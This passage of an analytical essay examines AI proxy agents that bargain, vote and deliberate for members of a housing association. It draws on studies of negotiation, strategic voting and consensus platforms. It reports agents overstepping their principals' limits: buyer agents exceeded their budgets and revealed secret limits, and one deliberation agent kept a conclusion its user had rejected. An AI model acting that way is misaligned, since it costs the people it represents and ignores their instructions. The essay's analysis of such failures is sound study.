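Having agents ask their owners when unsure should prevent some of this, but it works only if an agent can detect when it might be wrong. Suppose agents ask whenever their confidence is below 80 per cent. If the model they share misreads a proposal with 95 per cent confidence, none of them will ask, and the mistake will affect every member who uses that model. Agents could also ask about a few randomly chosen votes on which they are confident. A DAO that collected these answers would soon see whether the agents were making the same mistakes.

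The technical foundations are unfinished. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 papers and 20 industry projects on AI agents and blockchains. It found only isolated studies of agents in governance and no common approach to security. Of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI or agents, 2 had reached their final version. The paper also describes a trade-off between flexibility and verification. Current methods can prove that a simple voting script meets its specification, but they can't do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters.

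Blockchains are better suited to limiting what an agent may do. The framework of Xia and colleagues includes permissions that expire on a set date or cap how much an agent can spend. A member could let an agent vote for three months, and only on proposals below a certain amount. The agent would then lose the vote automatically even if the member forgot about it, whereas an ordinary delegation can stay with the same delegate for years.

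## Proxies that bargain and vote strategically

A proxy that negotiates has to make its own offers and decide when to stop, while one that votes picks from options somebody else has written. Suppose Ines and Marek want to refit the fourth-floor landing for €1,000. Ines wants a handrail, Marek wants no drilling before 10 a.m., and they have to divide the bill. A pooled agent acting for both could pick the terms with the highest Nash product, but two separate proxies have to find terms that both will accept.

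### What a negotiating proxy needs to know

A negotiating proxy's *mandate* is the instructions its principal gives it. Ines's mandate should include her priorities and how much of one thing she would give up for another. For example, she would pay €200 more to get the handrail, and she doesn't mind when the drilling starts. The proxy also needs to know the worst deal she would accept, which is one she likes just as much as the disagreement point (here, the old landing). That might be a handrail for €600.

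The mandate should limit the proxy's authority too. Ines might let it settle the price and the working hours, but forbid it from promising her vote on the lift in return. She also needs rules on what it can disclose. For example, she might allow it to tell Marek's proxy that she wants a handrail, but not that she would pay €600 for it.

Agents don't always follow such instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, all now old, haggle over the prices of real products in a simulation. Each buyer agent had instructions to reject any price above its budget and to reveal the budget only if necessary. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in 11.8 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3 per cent, and each of the other seven in less than 5 per cent. Many buyers also revealed their budgets early, and sellers then moved their prices towards that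 figure, sometimes above the list price.

Even a secret limit can weaken a proxy's bargaining. Buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and average discounts fell by up to nearly 9 percentage points as budgets grew. Ines should therefore give her proxy a target price as well as a limit. An ordinary program could also block any deal above €600, whatever the proxy agrees to.

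Priorities seem safer to disclose than limits. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side valued. The agents understood this early and accurately, but didn't reliably use it to get better terms. Opening offers affected the final deal much more, so Ines may want to choose her proxy's opening offer herself.

#### Honesty with one's own proxy

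Ines might also wonder whether to exaggerate when she briefs her proxy. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves that the most she can gain by misreporting is

W = max_{m ∈ Reach} U(m | θ) − U(π(θ) | θ).

Here θ is what she really wants, π(θ) is what the proxy does if she reports it honestly, and Reach is the set of actions she could get from the proxy with some report. U is her expected utility when the other proxies' behaviour stays the same. W is zero exactly when an honest report leads to the best action in Reach.

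Dube tested 25 language models that bid for a client in an auction. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and the only rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. If the client values the item at 200, a bid of *b* has an expected gain of (200 − b) × b/300, which is highest at 100. Without telling the models, Dube then added a cap that kept only 40 per cent of any part of a bid above 40. If the client honestly reports a value of 200, the cap reduces the bid from 100 to 64, and the expected gain falls from 33.3 to 29.0. If the client instead claims a value of 380, the cap reduces the bid from 190 to 100, which is the best bid. With all 25 models, clients did better on average by exaggerating.

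A rule that trims demands after proxies have made them would favour members who know to exaggerate over members who describe themselves honestly. The incentive to exaggerate disappears if a loyal proxy chooses the best action within a known limit.

### Advice, coaching and delegation

Ines could also negotiate for herself and use AI only for advice. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the shopping experiment, compared three kinds of AI help. Its 243 online participants played three bargaining games in groups of three. Each player had coloured chips with private values. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer chose one of them at random to make the trade.

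In each game, the whole group had access to one kind of help. An *adviser* suggested a move, which the player could accept or change. A *coach* commented on a move that the player had drafted. A *delegate* moved for the player, who couldn't change or veto the move. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could choose to play any turn without help.

The researchers measured *surplus*, the increase in the value of the players' chips, as a share of the largest increase possible for the group. Groups without AI had reached 0.537 in an earlier experiment.

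| Help available | Players who preferred it | Estimated group surplus | Change | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 0.543 | +0.006 | 1.00 |
| Coach | 15% | 0.563 | +0.026 | 1.00 |
| Delegate | 19% | 0.621 | +0.084 | 0.10 |

The remaining 21 per cent preferred no AI. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the help had no effect. For the delegate, it was 0.033 before the researchers corrected for three comparisons and 0.10 afterwards. The group gain is therefore only suggestive, although the paper's abstract calls it significant.

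The evidence for individual gains is weaker still. Access to a delegate raised the average player's surplus by 0.028, a third of the group's gain, with a corrected p-value of 0.20. About 35 per cent of players never used the delegate to make a proposal. Dividing 0.028 by the share who did gives 0.043 per user, with a corrected p-value of 0.18. But this calculation assumes that a delegate helps only the person who uses it, when it also changes the offers the other two players receive. Players who never used the delegate for proposals averaged 0.218 in these games, compared with 0.201 for those who did. The experiment suggests that a group may gain from delegates, but it can't show that Ines would gain by using one herself.

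#### Why advice helped so little

Zhu and colleagues think people filtered out good proposals. Players with an adviser asked for help with 55 per cent of their proposals and changed 29 per cent of the suggestions, more often to a smaller trade than a larger one. Fewer than a third of players with a coach changed their proposal after getting its feedback. In the adviser games, accepted trades created an average joint surplus of 3.20 when the proposer had used AI and 2.68 when they hadn't.

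This probably explains only part of the difference. Accepted trades that began with AI help were about as common in the adviser games as in the delegate games (158 and 160) and created nearly as much surplus (3.20 and 3.29). Trades that people proposed without help differed more, averaging 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. The delegates' offers may have encouraged other players to make better ones, but the researchers acknowledge that good bargainers may also have chosen to play without the delegate.

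The set-up also put the adviser and coach at a disadvantage. The model took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players little time to consider its suggestions. Players also couldn't tell who was using AI, and might have been more suspicious of the delegate's offers if they had known. The people who preferred small, even swaps were not necessarily making a mistake. Ines will meet Marek on the stairs for years, so a deal they both find fair may be worth more to her than a slightly larger total.

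### When one proxy bargains better

People who can afford a stronger model may get better terms from their proxies. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told an AI interviewer what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then traded in four parallel markets without consulting them again. In two markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees exchanged goods according to the results of one Opus-only market.

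In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Allowing for differences between items, Opus sellers got $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so these are sizeable amounts. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The principals who got worse deals mostly didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, employees gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate difference. But these employees could compare their results from all four markets, whereas an ordinary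 customer would see only one deal.

Instructions didn't make up for a weaker model. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on whether items sold, and aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. (Whether instructions change a proxy's influence in a deliberation is a separate question.)

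In the shopping experiment, a weak model cost sellers more than buyers. Zhu and colleagues compared three weaker models with a baseline in which both agents ran DeepSeek-R1. Buyers using a weaker model paid 1 to 2 per cent more, and sellers using one received 7 to 14 per cent less. Since the sellers' costs stayed the same, their profits must have fallen by a larger percentage. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) analyses 1,049 games in which one agent asks for something that another holds, and likewise concludes that the agent receiving the request decides the outcome. If this also holds in the association, a weak proxy does the most harm to a member who has something that others want, such as a parking space.

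#### One model for everyone

The association could require every member to use the same model, so that nobody could buy better terms with a more expensive one. This would remove the kind of advantage that Opus had over Haiku, but the members' positions would still be unequal, because the outcome if negotiations failed would suit some of them better than others.

A common model also has drawbacks. If it settles too early, it does so for all 100 members, and a roofing firm that learns this can exploit them all. Its errors and default opinions would affect all the proxies' votes. One company might hold both sides' secret limits in every negotiation between neighbours. And if the association picks a cheap model to save money, members can't choose a better one.

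Restricting what proxies can write to each other doesn't seem to be enough. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared supply-chain negotiations with and without free-text messages. Without messages, buyers using Gemini 3 Flash got 45.9 per cent of the gains instead of 51.4 per cent, while with some OpenAI models the gains shifted towards buyers. Five other models showed no detectable change.

A less drastic remedy is to let members choose their models but rerun a sample of negotiations with the two sides' models swapped. Members could then see how much their choice of model had worsened their results. The association could also set a minimum standard and pay for a model that meets it.

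Some negotiations could be replaced with a procedure that doesn't reward bargaining skill. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested this with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems such as matching job seekers with companies. In *deferred acceptance*, each job seeker's agent submits a ranking, and the procedure sends an application to their first choice. Each company provisionally keeps its favourite applicant and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until there are no new applications. A job seeker can't do better by submitting a false ranking, so a proxy only needs to report its principal's preferences accurately.

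A match is *stable* if no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to the partners they got. In every setting, deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86 per cent of trials. One form of free negotiation never did better than 60 per cent. The other usually stayed below 70 per cent, although it reached 99 or 100 in a few settings. The association could use a similar procedure to match members with parking spaces, but that wouldn't help Ines and Marek divide a bill.

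### Voting for a second choice

Honesty isn't always the best policy in a vote. Suppose the association must choose one of three contractors, A, B and C, under *plurality rule*, where each member names one option and the option with the most votes wins. The members' true rankings are as follows:

- 45 members prefer A, then B, then C.
- 35 members prefer B, then C, then A.
- 20 members prefer C, then B, then A.

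If everyone votes honestly, A wins with 45 votes to B's 35 and C's 20. But if C's 20 supporters vote for B, B wins 55 to 45, and those supporters get their second choice instead of their last. This is *strategic voting*, in which people misstate their preferences on a ballot to get a result they prefer.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that no reasonable rule of this kind can rule it out. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that use voters' rankings to pick one winner without any element of chance. If at least three options can win and no voter is a dictator whose favourite always wins, there is some set of rankings for which one voter can do better by lying. In the notation of Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, a false ballot *q* is a profitable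 manipulation for voter *i* if

f(q, P₋ᵢ) ≻ᵢ f(b, P₋ᵢ),

where *b* is the voter's honest ballot, P₋ᵢ is everyone else's ballots, f gives the winner and ≻ᵢ means that voter *i* prefers the option on the left.

If everyone else votes honestly, no single supporter of C can change which contractor wins. But suppose the association breaks ties in favour of A, and ten of C's supporters have already switched to B, tying A and B at 45 votes each. An eleventh supporter can then make B win by switching.

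The theorem's conditions exclude some cases. With only two options, honest voting is always best under majority rule. It is also best if the association follows one ballot drawn at random, but few associations would want to choose a contractor that way.

#### A pact between proxies

The 35 supporters of B also prefer C to A, so they could vote for C instead. The result depends on which group gives way:

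| | The 35 vote for B | The 35 vote for C |
|---|---|---|
| **The 20 vote for C** | A wins with 45 | C wins with 55 |
| **The 20 vote for B** | B wins with 55 | A wins with 45 |

If neither group switches to the other's choice, or if both do, A wins. The groups would do better to agree beforehand on B or C, but each wants the other to concede. Neighbours rarely organise such a pact before a vote on a contractor, but their proxies could negotiate one in seconds. Nobody would need to enforce it, because once the 20 expect the 35 to vote for B, voting for C would only help elect A, the contractor they like least.

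The pact arguably improves the result here, because 55 members prefer B to A and 80 prefer B to C. A different voting rule could produce the same result without strategic voting. *Instant-runoff voting* removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers each of its votes to that voter's next choice. If members rank the options honestly, C drops out, its 20 votes go to B, and B wins by 55 to 45.

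Instant-runoff voting also rewards dishonesty in some elections, as the theorem implies, but voters may find the opportunities harder to use. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate eight voting methods in elections with 5 to 21 voters. With only partial information about the other ballots, the networks often succeeded against Borda count but not against instant-runoff voting, even though a manipulator with full information could gain considerably under it. The most resistant methods overall were Minimax and Split Cycle, which both elect any option that beats every other in pairwise comparisons.

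### Who gains when strategy is cheap

With five options, a voter can submit only 120 rankings or 32 approval ballots. If a proxy knows the other ballots, it can calculate which option would win with each possible ballot and choose the one with the best result for its voter. Ten options allow about 3.6 million rankings, which a computer can still check quickly. The proxy's language model can run a short program to do this instead of reasoning through it.

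It isn't yet clear how often models would find or use such opportunities unaided. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues built a benchmark of 600 small elections, half of them open to manipulation, but haven't reported results for any language model. Random ballots succeed in 22 per cent of the elections open to manipulation, so a model would have to do better than that to show skill. In the matching experiments of Hoshino and colleagues, models reported their preferences honestly more often than people had in comparable experiments. But they weren't always more honest under a rule where lying can't help than under one where it sometimes can, so their honesty may not come from calculating incentives.

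Information about other people's ballots is harder to get than computing power. A member who asks a few neighbours can estimate the count only roughly, but a company that runs most of the proxies could know nearly all of it and coordinate the 11 supporters of C needed to elect B. Members will probably gain most if their proxy comes from a large provider, many like-minded neighbours use the same provider, and their second choice is close to winning. Someone who votes without a proxy would have an equal vote but much less information.

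Being better at strategy isn't always an advantage. Suppose B's 35 supporters have proxies that vote strategically, while C's 20 supporters have simple ones that always vote honestly. The strategic proxies can work out that the simple proxies won't switch, so their best move is to vote for C. C's supporters then get their favourite contractor, while the larger group gets its second choice.

Strategic voting also requires more information about the principal. Under plurality rule, a proxy can vote honestly if it has only a member's first choice, C, but to vote strategically it also needs her preference between A and B. If it infers that preference from the model's default opinion and is wrong, its vote could help elect the contractor she likes least.

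The association could forbid proxies to vote strategically, but members could still lie to them. A supporter of C who expects a close contest between A and B could tell her proxy that B is her favourite. Dube's formula implies that she has a reason to lie whenever a false ballot would get her a better result and her proxy wouldn't cast it if she were honest. A ban would therefore limit strategic voting to members who understand the voting rule and the likely count and are willing to lie to their proxies.

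## Proxies that deliberate and draft a shared position

Some group decisions produce a text, such as a set of house rules. Suppose the housing association needs a rule on letting flats to tourists, and nobody has drafted any options. The members' proxies have to exchange opinions, propose wording and find a position for the whole building before they can vote or haggle.

Habermolt, the public platform that Low and colleagues built, works this way. When they published their results in May 2026, it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

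### From an interview to a shared statement

If Ines joined Habermolt, her agent would interview her and keep notes, which would form its *memory*. It would then check the open deliberations on a schedule she sets and join those for which it judges its memory sufficient, so it might join one she doesn't know about. She could also ask it to join a deliberation on a topic she picks, and it would interview her about that topic before writing anything.

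The agent then writes an opinion of two to four sentences. Its instructions are to open with a clear claim, avoid hedging and leave out the other side's case. If the memory gives no clear signal, the agent should say it has no clear position. These instructions discourage vague opinions, but they suit people with firm views better than people with mixed ones. Ines dislikes the noise that tourists make, but she knows that a neighbour needs the income. A proxy that follows the instructions may leave out one of these two considerations.

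Agents can read all the opinions in a deliberation. If an important position seems to be missing, an agent may write a *candidate statement*, which should express common ground. Every agent then ranks all the candidates by how well they fit its user's values, and agents are instructed to rank vague ones low. A voting rule combines the rankings to choose the winner, called the *consensus statement*. Most deliberations have no closing date, and the platform recalculates the winner whenever someone adds a statement or edits an agent's work.

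### The Schulze method

The voting rule is the *Schulze method*, which Markus Schulze proposed in 1997. It compares the statements in pairs, and a statement that beats each of the others wins. The method's more complicated steps matter only when there is no such statement.

Suppose the association's 100 agents rank three statements. The first would ban tourist lets, the second would cap them at 60 nights a year, and the third would allow them for a fee.

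| Agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Ban | Cap | Fee |
| 30 | Cap | Fee | Ban |
| 25 | Fee | Ban | Cap |

The ban beats the cap 70 to 30, the cap beats the fee 75 to 25, and the fee beats the ban 55 to 45, so each statement loses to one of the others.

To break such a cycle, the method looks at chains of wins. A *path* from one statement to another is a series of pairwise wins that connects them, and its strength is the smallest number of votes for any win in the series. The method compares the strongest paths in both directions:

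p(A, B) = max over all paths from A to B of (the smallest winning vote on the path).

A wins if p(A, B) is at least as large as p(B, A) for every other statement B.

The path from the ban to the cap is a single win with 70 votes. The path back goes from the cap to the fee (75 votes) and then to the ban (55 votes), so its strength is 55. The ban therefore ranks ahead of the cap. It also ranks ahead of the fee, because the path through the cap has a strength of 70 and the direct path back has a strength of 55. The ban wins, although 55 agents prefer the fee to it. When three statements form a cycle, the method in effect discards the narrowest of the three wins.

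#### Statements that arrive late

The method needs complete rankings, but agents can add statements at any time. Habermolt therefore inserts each new statement at the median rank of every existing ranking. If an agent has ranked four statements, the fifth goes between the second and third. The agent can change this placement the next time it runs.

Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, but it makes it hard for a new statement to win immediately. Each agent has two of the four old statements in its top half, so at least one of the four is in the top half of at least half the rankings. Some agents must move the new statement up before it can beat that one.

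But the starting position is the same whether Ines would love the new statement or hate it, so her opinion has no influence until her agent reviews the statement. If Marek's agent runs every day and hers runs once a month, his wishes could shape the result for weeks before hers do.

Automatic insertion also weakens one advantage of the Schulze method, which is that near-copies of a statement neither help nor hurt it as long as every agent ranks them next to each other. (Under Borda count, near-copies of one roof deal were enough to make it win.) This advantage is useful when language models write the candidate statements, since they may well write similar ones. But Habermolt first puts a copy in the middle of each agent's ranking, which may be far from the original, so the protection begins only when agents have ranked the copy themselves.

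### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues checked whether agents expressed different views by measuring the *cosine similarity* between opinions in the same deliberation. The method represents each text as a list of numbers and compares the lists. A value near 1 means two texts are almost the same.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| On its own, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
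| On its own, running outside the platform | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions started with "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues note that all but one of the agents had a substantial memory of their user, but they count any memory of at least 200 characters, or about two sentences, as substantial.

Agents with longer memories didn't have more distinctive opinions either. The correlation between the length of an agent's memory and its opinion's similarity to the others was slightly positive, at 0.15. An agent with a long file on Ines's taste in music and her work as a nurse would learn little from it about her views on tourist lets, so it would have to use the model's default opinion. That would explain why the autonomous texts resemble each other. The agents outside the platform probably used a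 wider range of models, but their opinions were just as similar, so the problem may not be specific to one model.

The evidence for topic interviews is weaker than the difference in the averages suggests. There were only 33 such opinions, and people who ask their agent to join a particular deliberation may have more unusual views on its topic than other users do. Cosine similarity also picks up shared wording, so two opinions could score high because the model that wrote them often opens with the same phrase. Low and colleagues acknowledge that diversity is not a perfect measure of representation. A more direct test would be to interview people on a topic after their agents had written about it, then ask which of the two opinions was closer to their own.

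### Agreeable or specific

Low and colleagues also used ten of the platform's deliberations to compare ten ways of producing a consensus statement from the same opinions. They wanted a statement that participants would recognise as their own and that a policymaker could act on.

Language models judged both qualities. For representativeness, the judge received an agent's memory and opinion and chose between two statements, one from the method in question and one that a single model had written from all the opinions. It made each choice twice, with the statements in both orders, and only consistent choices counted. For *actionability*, the judge gave each statement a score from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. These are the results for five of the methods from the two judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5:

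| Method | Wins against baseline: GPT | Wins against baseline: Claude | Actionability: GPT | Actionability: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt with the Schulze method | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Habermolt's rankings with another voting rule | 57% | 88% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| One model writes the statement (baseline) | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One model writes it, with instructions to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
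| One model writes 15 candidates and agents rank them | 24% | 36% | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Habermolt's process produced the most representative statements according to both judges, and the model instructed to be specific produced the most actionable ones. Low and colleagues conclude that the two goals conflict. Statements that stay close to what everyone shares tend to be general, and naming a deadline or an authority gives people something to reject.

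The two judges' results differ on how severe this conflict is. GPT-5.4 mini chose the specific statement over the baseline only 26 per cent of the time, which fits the conclusion that agents don't recognise it as theirs. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 87 per cent of the time, almost as often as it chose Habermolt's. If the second judge is right, a group could get a much more useful statement while losing very little agreement. No user of the platform rated the statements, so it isn't clear which judge is closer to people's opinions.

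Low and colleagues had expected agents to distort their statements in order to win, and take the results as evidence against this. But Habermolt also had more time, which could account for part of its lead. Its agents wrote and ranked statements over several weeks, while the other architectures worked in a single round.

Even the most representative statements were rather empty. A score of 2 means that a statement gives a direction without specifics, such as "AI systems should be transparent and accountable", and Habermolt's winning statements averaged about 2 or less. In the association, a comparable statement would be something like "Owners should let flats to tourists responsibly". Low and Duys compare the process to a popularity contest in which bland statements win because nobody objects to them.

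As one remedy, they and their colleagues suggest having a model make the winning statement more specific afterwards. But the model might add a limit of 60 nights that no agent had ranked, so the agents should rank the new version before the association adopts it.

Low and Duys also warn that people could game the process by entering several agents or by making their agent's position more extreme. If Marek enters ten agents, for example, he gets ten rankings. The association could prevent this by checking each agent against its list of members, but a public website has no such list.

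### What users corrected

Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements, and the platform recalculates the result immediately. But of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform's own software, only 8 had ever revised one. The platform also sent users a weekly email about the action that a language model judged most likely to misrepresent them.

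Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, and others may never have looked. Low and Duys add that people have little reason to check an agent when the deliberation won't change anything. The low number is therefore weak evidence about the agents' accuracy, and it leaves open whether silence amounts to consent.

The few corrections, recorded in 15 complaints from users to their agents, show more about what goes wrong. Some users wanted weaker claims, such as "generally" instead of "always". Others wanted to add a second position that the agent had left out. The instructions against hedging could have caused both problems. One user couldn't understand the opinion at all and asked for simpler language.

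The agents' rewrites didn't always help. One user objected to an opinion in favour of world government, citing the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent conceded the historical point but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up. Even a successful correction to the memory affects only future opinions. Ines has to find and correct similar mistakes in earlier deliberations herself, which takes more work the more deliberations her agent has joined.

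### What happens to dissenters

A single consensus statement can leave out a minority, much as approval voting left out the rear building. If the agents of 60 members rank every version of a ban above every version of a cap or a fee, a ban will win whatever the other 40 propose. The 40 can at most affect which version wins, and only if the 60 disagree about that.

A consensus statement can read as if everybody supported it, whereas the minutes of a majority vote would record the votes against. Habermolt shows how agents ranked each candidate statement, so a careful reader can find the disagreement, but someone who quotes only the winning statement will leave it out.

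One alternative is to report that the group didn't agree. *KITA AI* (Curto, 2026) describes a system in which agents play people with different backgrounds and discuss a policy. It treats a failure to converge as a finding and gives policymakers the reasons behind each position. These agents are simulations, but a group of proxies could report its disagreements in the same way.

#### A proportional slate

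Fish, Gölz and colleagues propose publishing several statements instead of one. Their method in *Generative Social Choice* (2023) produces a *slate* of *k* statements for *n* people, with each statement representing about *n*/*k* of them. If the association wants five statements for its 100 members, each represents 20 people. The process works as follows:

1. Find 20 members and a statement for which the least satisfied of the 20 is as satisfied as possible.
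2. Add the statement to the slate and set those 20 members aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining members until the slate is full.

If sixty members want a ban on tourist lets and forty want to allow them under conditions, with no overlap between the two camps, the slate will have three statements for a ban and two against it. The three may give different reasons, such as noise, rents and strangers having keys.

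The guarantee behind this is *balanced justified representation*, which applies the idea of proportional voting rules to statements that nobody has written yet. It requires some way of assigning people to the statements on the slate, about *n*/*k* to each, so that no neglected group remains. A group *S* is neglected if it has at least *n*/*k* members and there is a possible statement α and a level of satisfaction θ such that, for every member *i*,

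uᵢ(α) ≥ θ and uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ,

where uᵢ is the person's satisfaction and ω(i) is the statement that represents them. In other words, twenty members could all have been reasonably happy with one more statement, but none of them is that happy with the one they got.

The process can't produce such a group. Just before it first sets aside someone from *S*, all of *S* is still available, so it could choose 20 members of *S* with statement α and satisfy each of them to at least θ. Because it always chooses the best option for the least satisfied person, everyone it sets aside at that step must be satisfied to at least θ. That includes the person from *S*, which contradicts the assumption that nobody in *S* reached θ.

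With *k* = 1, the process must choose one statement for all 100 members, so it maximises the satisfaction of whoever likes that statement least. This maximin rule is likely to favour the kind of inoffensive text that Low and Duys complain about. A longer slate allows bolder statements because each has to please only part of the group.

#### Word limits and wrong predictions

A language model has to write statements for groups of people and predict how much each person would like statements they haven't seen. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the method to models that make mistakes at these tasks. It also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on their total length. If the limit is 100 words for 100 members, a 20-word statement needs 20 supporters.

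In their example, nine of ten people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite. A slate with one short statement for each side includes everybody but suggests an even split. The balanced version gives nine tenths of the text to the majority and one tenth to the dissenter, who gets ten words in a 100-word summary. In the association, a lone dissenter among a hundred members would get one word of such a summary, which is too little to express their view.

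The guarantee weakens as the model's predictions get worse. In the theory, it depends on the largest error β for any person and any statement, not the average error. This matters because models often predict some groups less accurately than others. If a model greatly overestimates how much people on the upper floors like a statement by the ground floor, it may set them aside as satisfied and never write a statement for them.

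According to Boehmer and colleagues, a pilot by Fish and colleagues with hundreds of participants produced five statements on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and these represented American opinion well. Boehmer and colleagues tested their own version, based on the older model GPT-4o, on four sets of texts from drug reviews and a Polis deliberation. Their version did better than four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality.

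A slate can't replace the rule, because the association can't both ban tourist lets and allow them. It would be most useful as a summary that members read before they vote. The forty who want to allow lets may still lose, but the other sixty will have read their reasons.

### Which agents get their way

Habermolt's agents read each other's opinions but don't reply to one another. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, had agents argue in a group chat. Each simulated group had five agents, each representing one of 368 invented people, or *personas*. The group divided a budget between four priorities on a given topic. For AI and the economy, the priorities were growth, protection of human jobs, higher taxes on AI companies and a universal basic income. After each round of messages,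 another model drafted or revised the budget.

Each persona had first stated the budget it wanted and talked to its agent about the topic. The agent wasn't allowed to invent opinions or accept proposals for its persona, but it could change the position it argued for if the discussion undermined the persona's reasons.

The researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions, models and speaking order, then measured how similar the final budget was to each persona's. Across 5,947 deliberations with models from several companies, agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, asked for specific percentages or spoke later in the round. Claude Opus 5 was the most influential model and Mistral Large the least.

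Anthis and colleagues give exact figures for these effects from a second set of 6,000 deliberations, in which all the agents used Google's Gemini models. Final budgets were 75.0 per cent similar to what a persona in the group wanted, compared with 68.8 per cent for a persona outside it. A persona therefore gained roughly 6.2 percentage points from having an agent in the discussion.

| Change for one agent | Gain in similarity (percentage points) |
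|---|---|
| Messages 10 words longer | 0.36 |
| Cooperativeness one point lower on a scale of 1 to 10 | 0.34 |
| States the persona's exact percentages | 2.45 |
| Exaggerates the persona's percentages | 2.12 |
| Speaks one place later in each round | 0.44 |
| Uses the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.28 |

Some of these effects are large compared with the 6.2-point benefit of having an agent at all. If each one-point change in cooperativeness has the same effect, lowering it from 10 to 1 is worth about 3 points, or half that benefit. More analytical arguments made no measurable difference.

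In Project Deal, the choice of model mattered more than instructions to bargain hard, which had little effect. Here, telling the agent to name exact numbers had a larger effect than the choice between Gemini models. An association that gives everyone the same model would therefore still have unequal proxies. Members who know they want 35 per cent for repairs, and think to tell their agent, would do better than those who only say that repairs are important.

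Stating a number isn't necessarily unfair, because it gives the group accurate information it would otherwise lack. Exaggeration is harder to defend, but it didn't help the agents that tried it in this experiment. The researchers told some agents to wait for the first draft and then demand far more than their persona wanted, such as 100 per cent for a priority that should get 60. These agents did slightly worse than those that gave the true figures, although the difference was too small to be significant.

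Length and stubbornness are less like information. If Ines's agent gets more for her by writing long messages and refusing to compromise, her gain may well come at the expense of people who disagree with her. Once everybody knows that this works, all 100 agents may do it. The advantage would then shrink or disappear, and members would get a longer and less pleasant discussion.

#### Limits on speaking

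Anthis and colleagues suggest *speaking budgets* as a possible remedy but haven't tested them. Each agent could, for example, speak up to ten times and choose when.

A budget of messages for each agent could stop one agent from dominating by posting constantly, but it would leave most of the measured advantages in place. An agent could still write ten very long messages unless the budget also limited words, and it could still refuse to compromise. Letting agents choose when to speak might even make things worse, because speaking late is an advantage and every agent would have a reason to save its messages for the end. Rotating the speaking order would address this advantage more directly, but it would also need to be tested.

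#### Getting what others want anyway

In another 1,000 simulated deliberations, agents wrote rules for large groups of AI agents. Before the discussion, each persona named the one rule it wanted most. Afterwards, 90 per cent of personas found this rule in their own group's policy, but 69 per cent also found it in the policy of a group they had no part in. The 90 per cent figure is therefore weaker evidence of good representation than it seems.

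Most personas, then, didn't need an agent to get the rule. More than nine in ten policies required human approval for some kinds of action, so a persona that wanted this would usually get it anyway. The difference of about 22 percentage points is a better estimate of what representation added. The personas judged whether a rule matched, so these figures also depend on the models that played them.

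### How people rated their agents

Anthis and colleagues then ran a study with 746 people in the United States. Each participant tried three processes in random order, with a different topic for each:

- In *direct discussion*, the participant chatted with AI personas while a model drafted the budget.
- With *pluralistic agents*, an agent interviewed the participant briefly and then represented them in a discussion with other AI agents.
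- With a *single AI*, one model interviewed the participant and the AI personas and wrote the budget alone. This is a pooled agent.

At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with each process from 1 to 10. Direct discussion averaged 7.6, agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. People apparently prefer speaking for themselves to having their own agent, and prefer their own agent to a model that acts for everyone.

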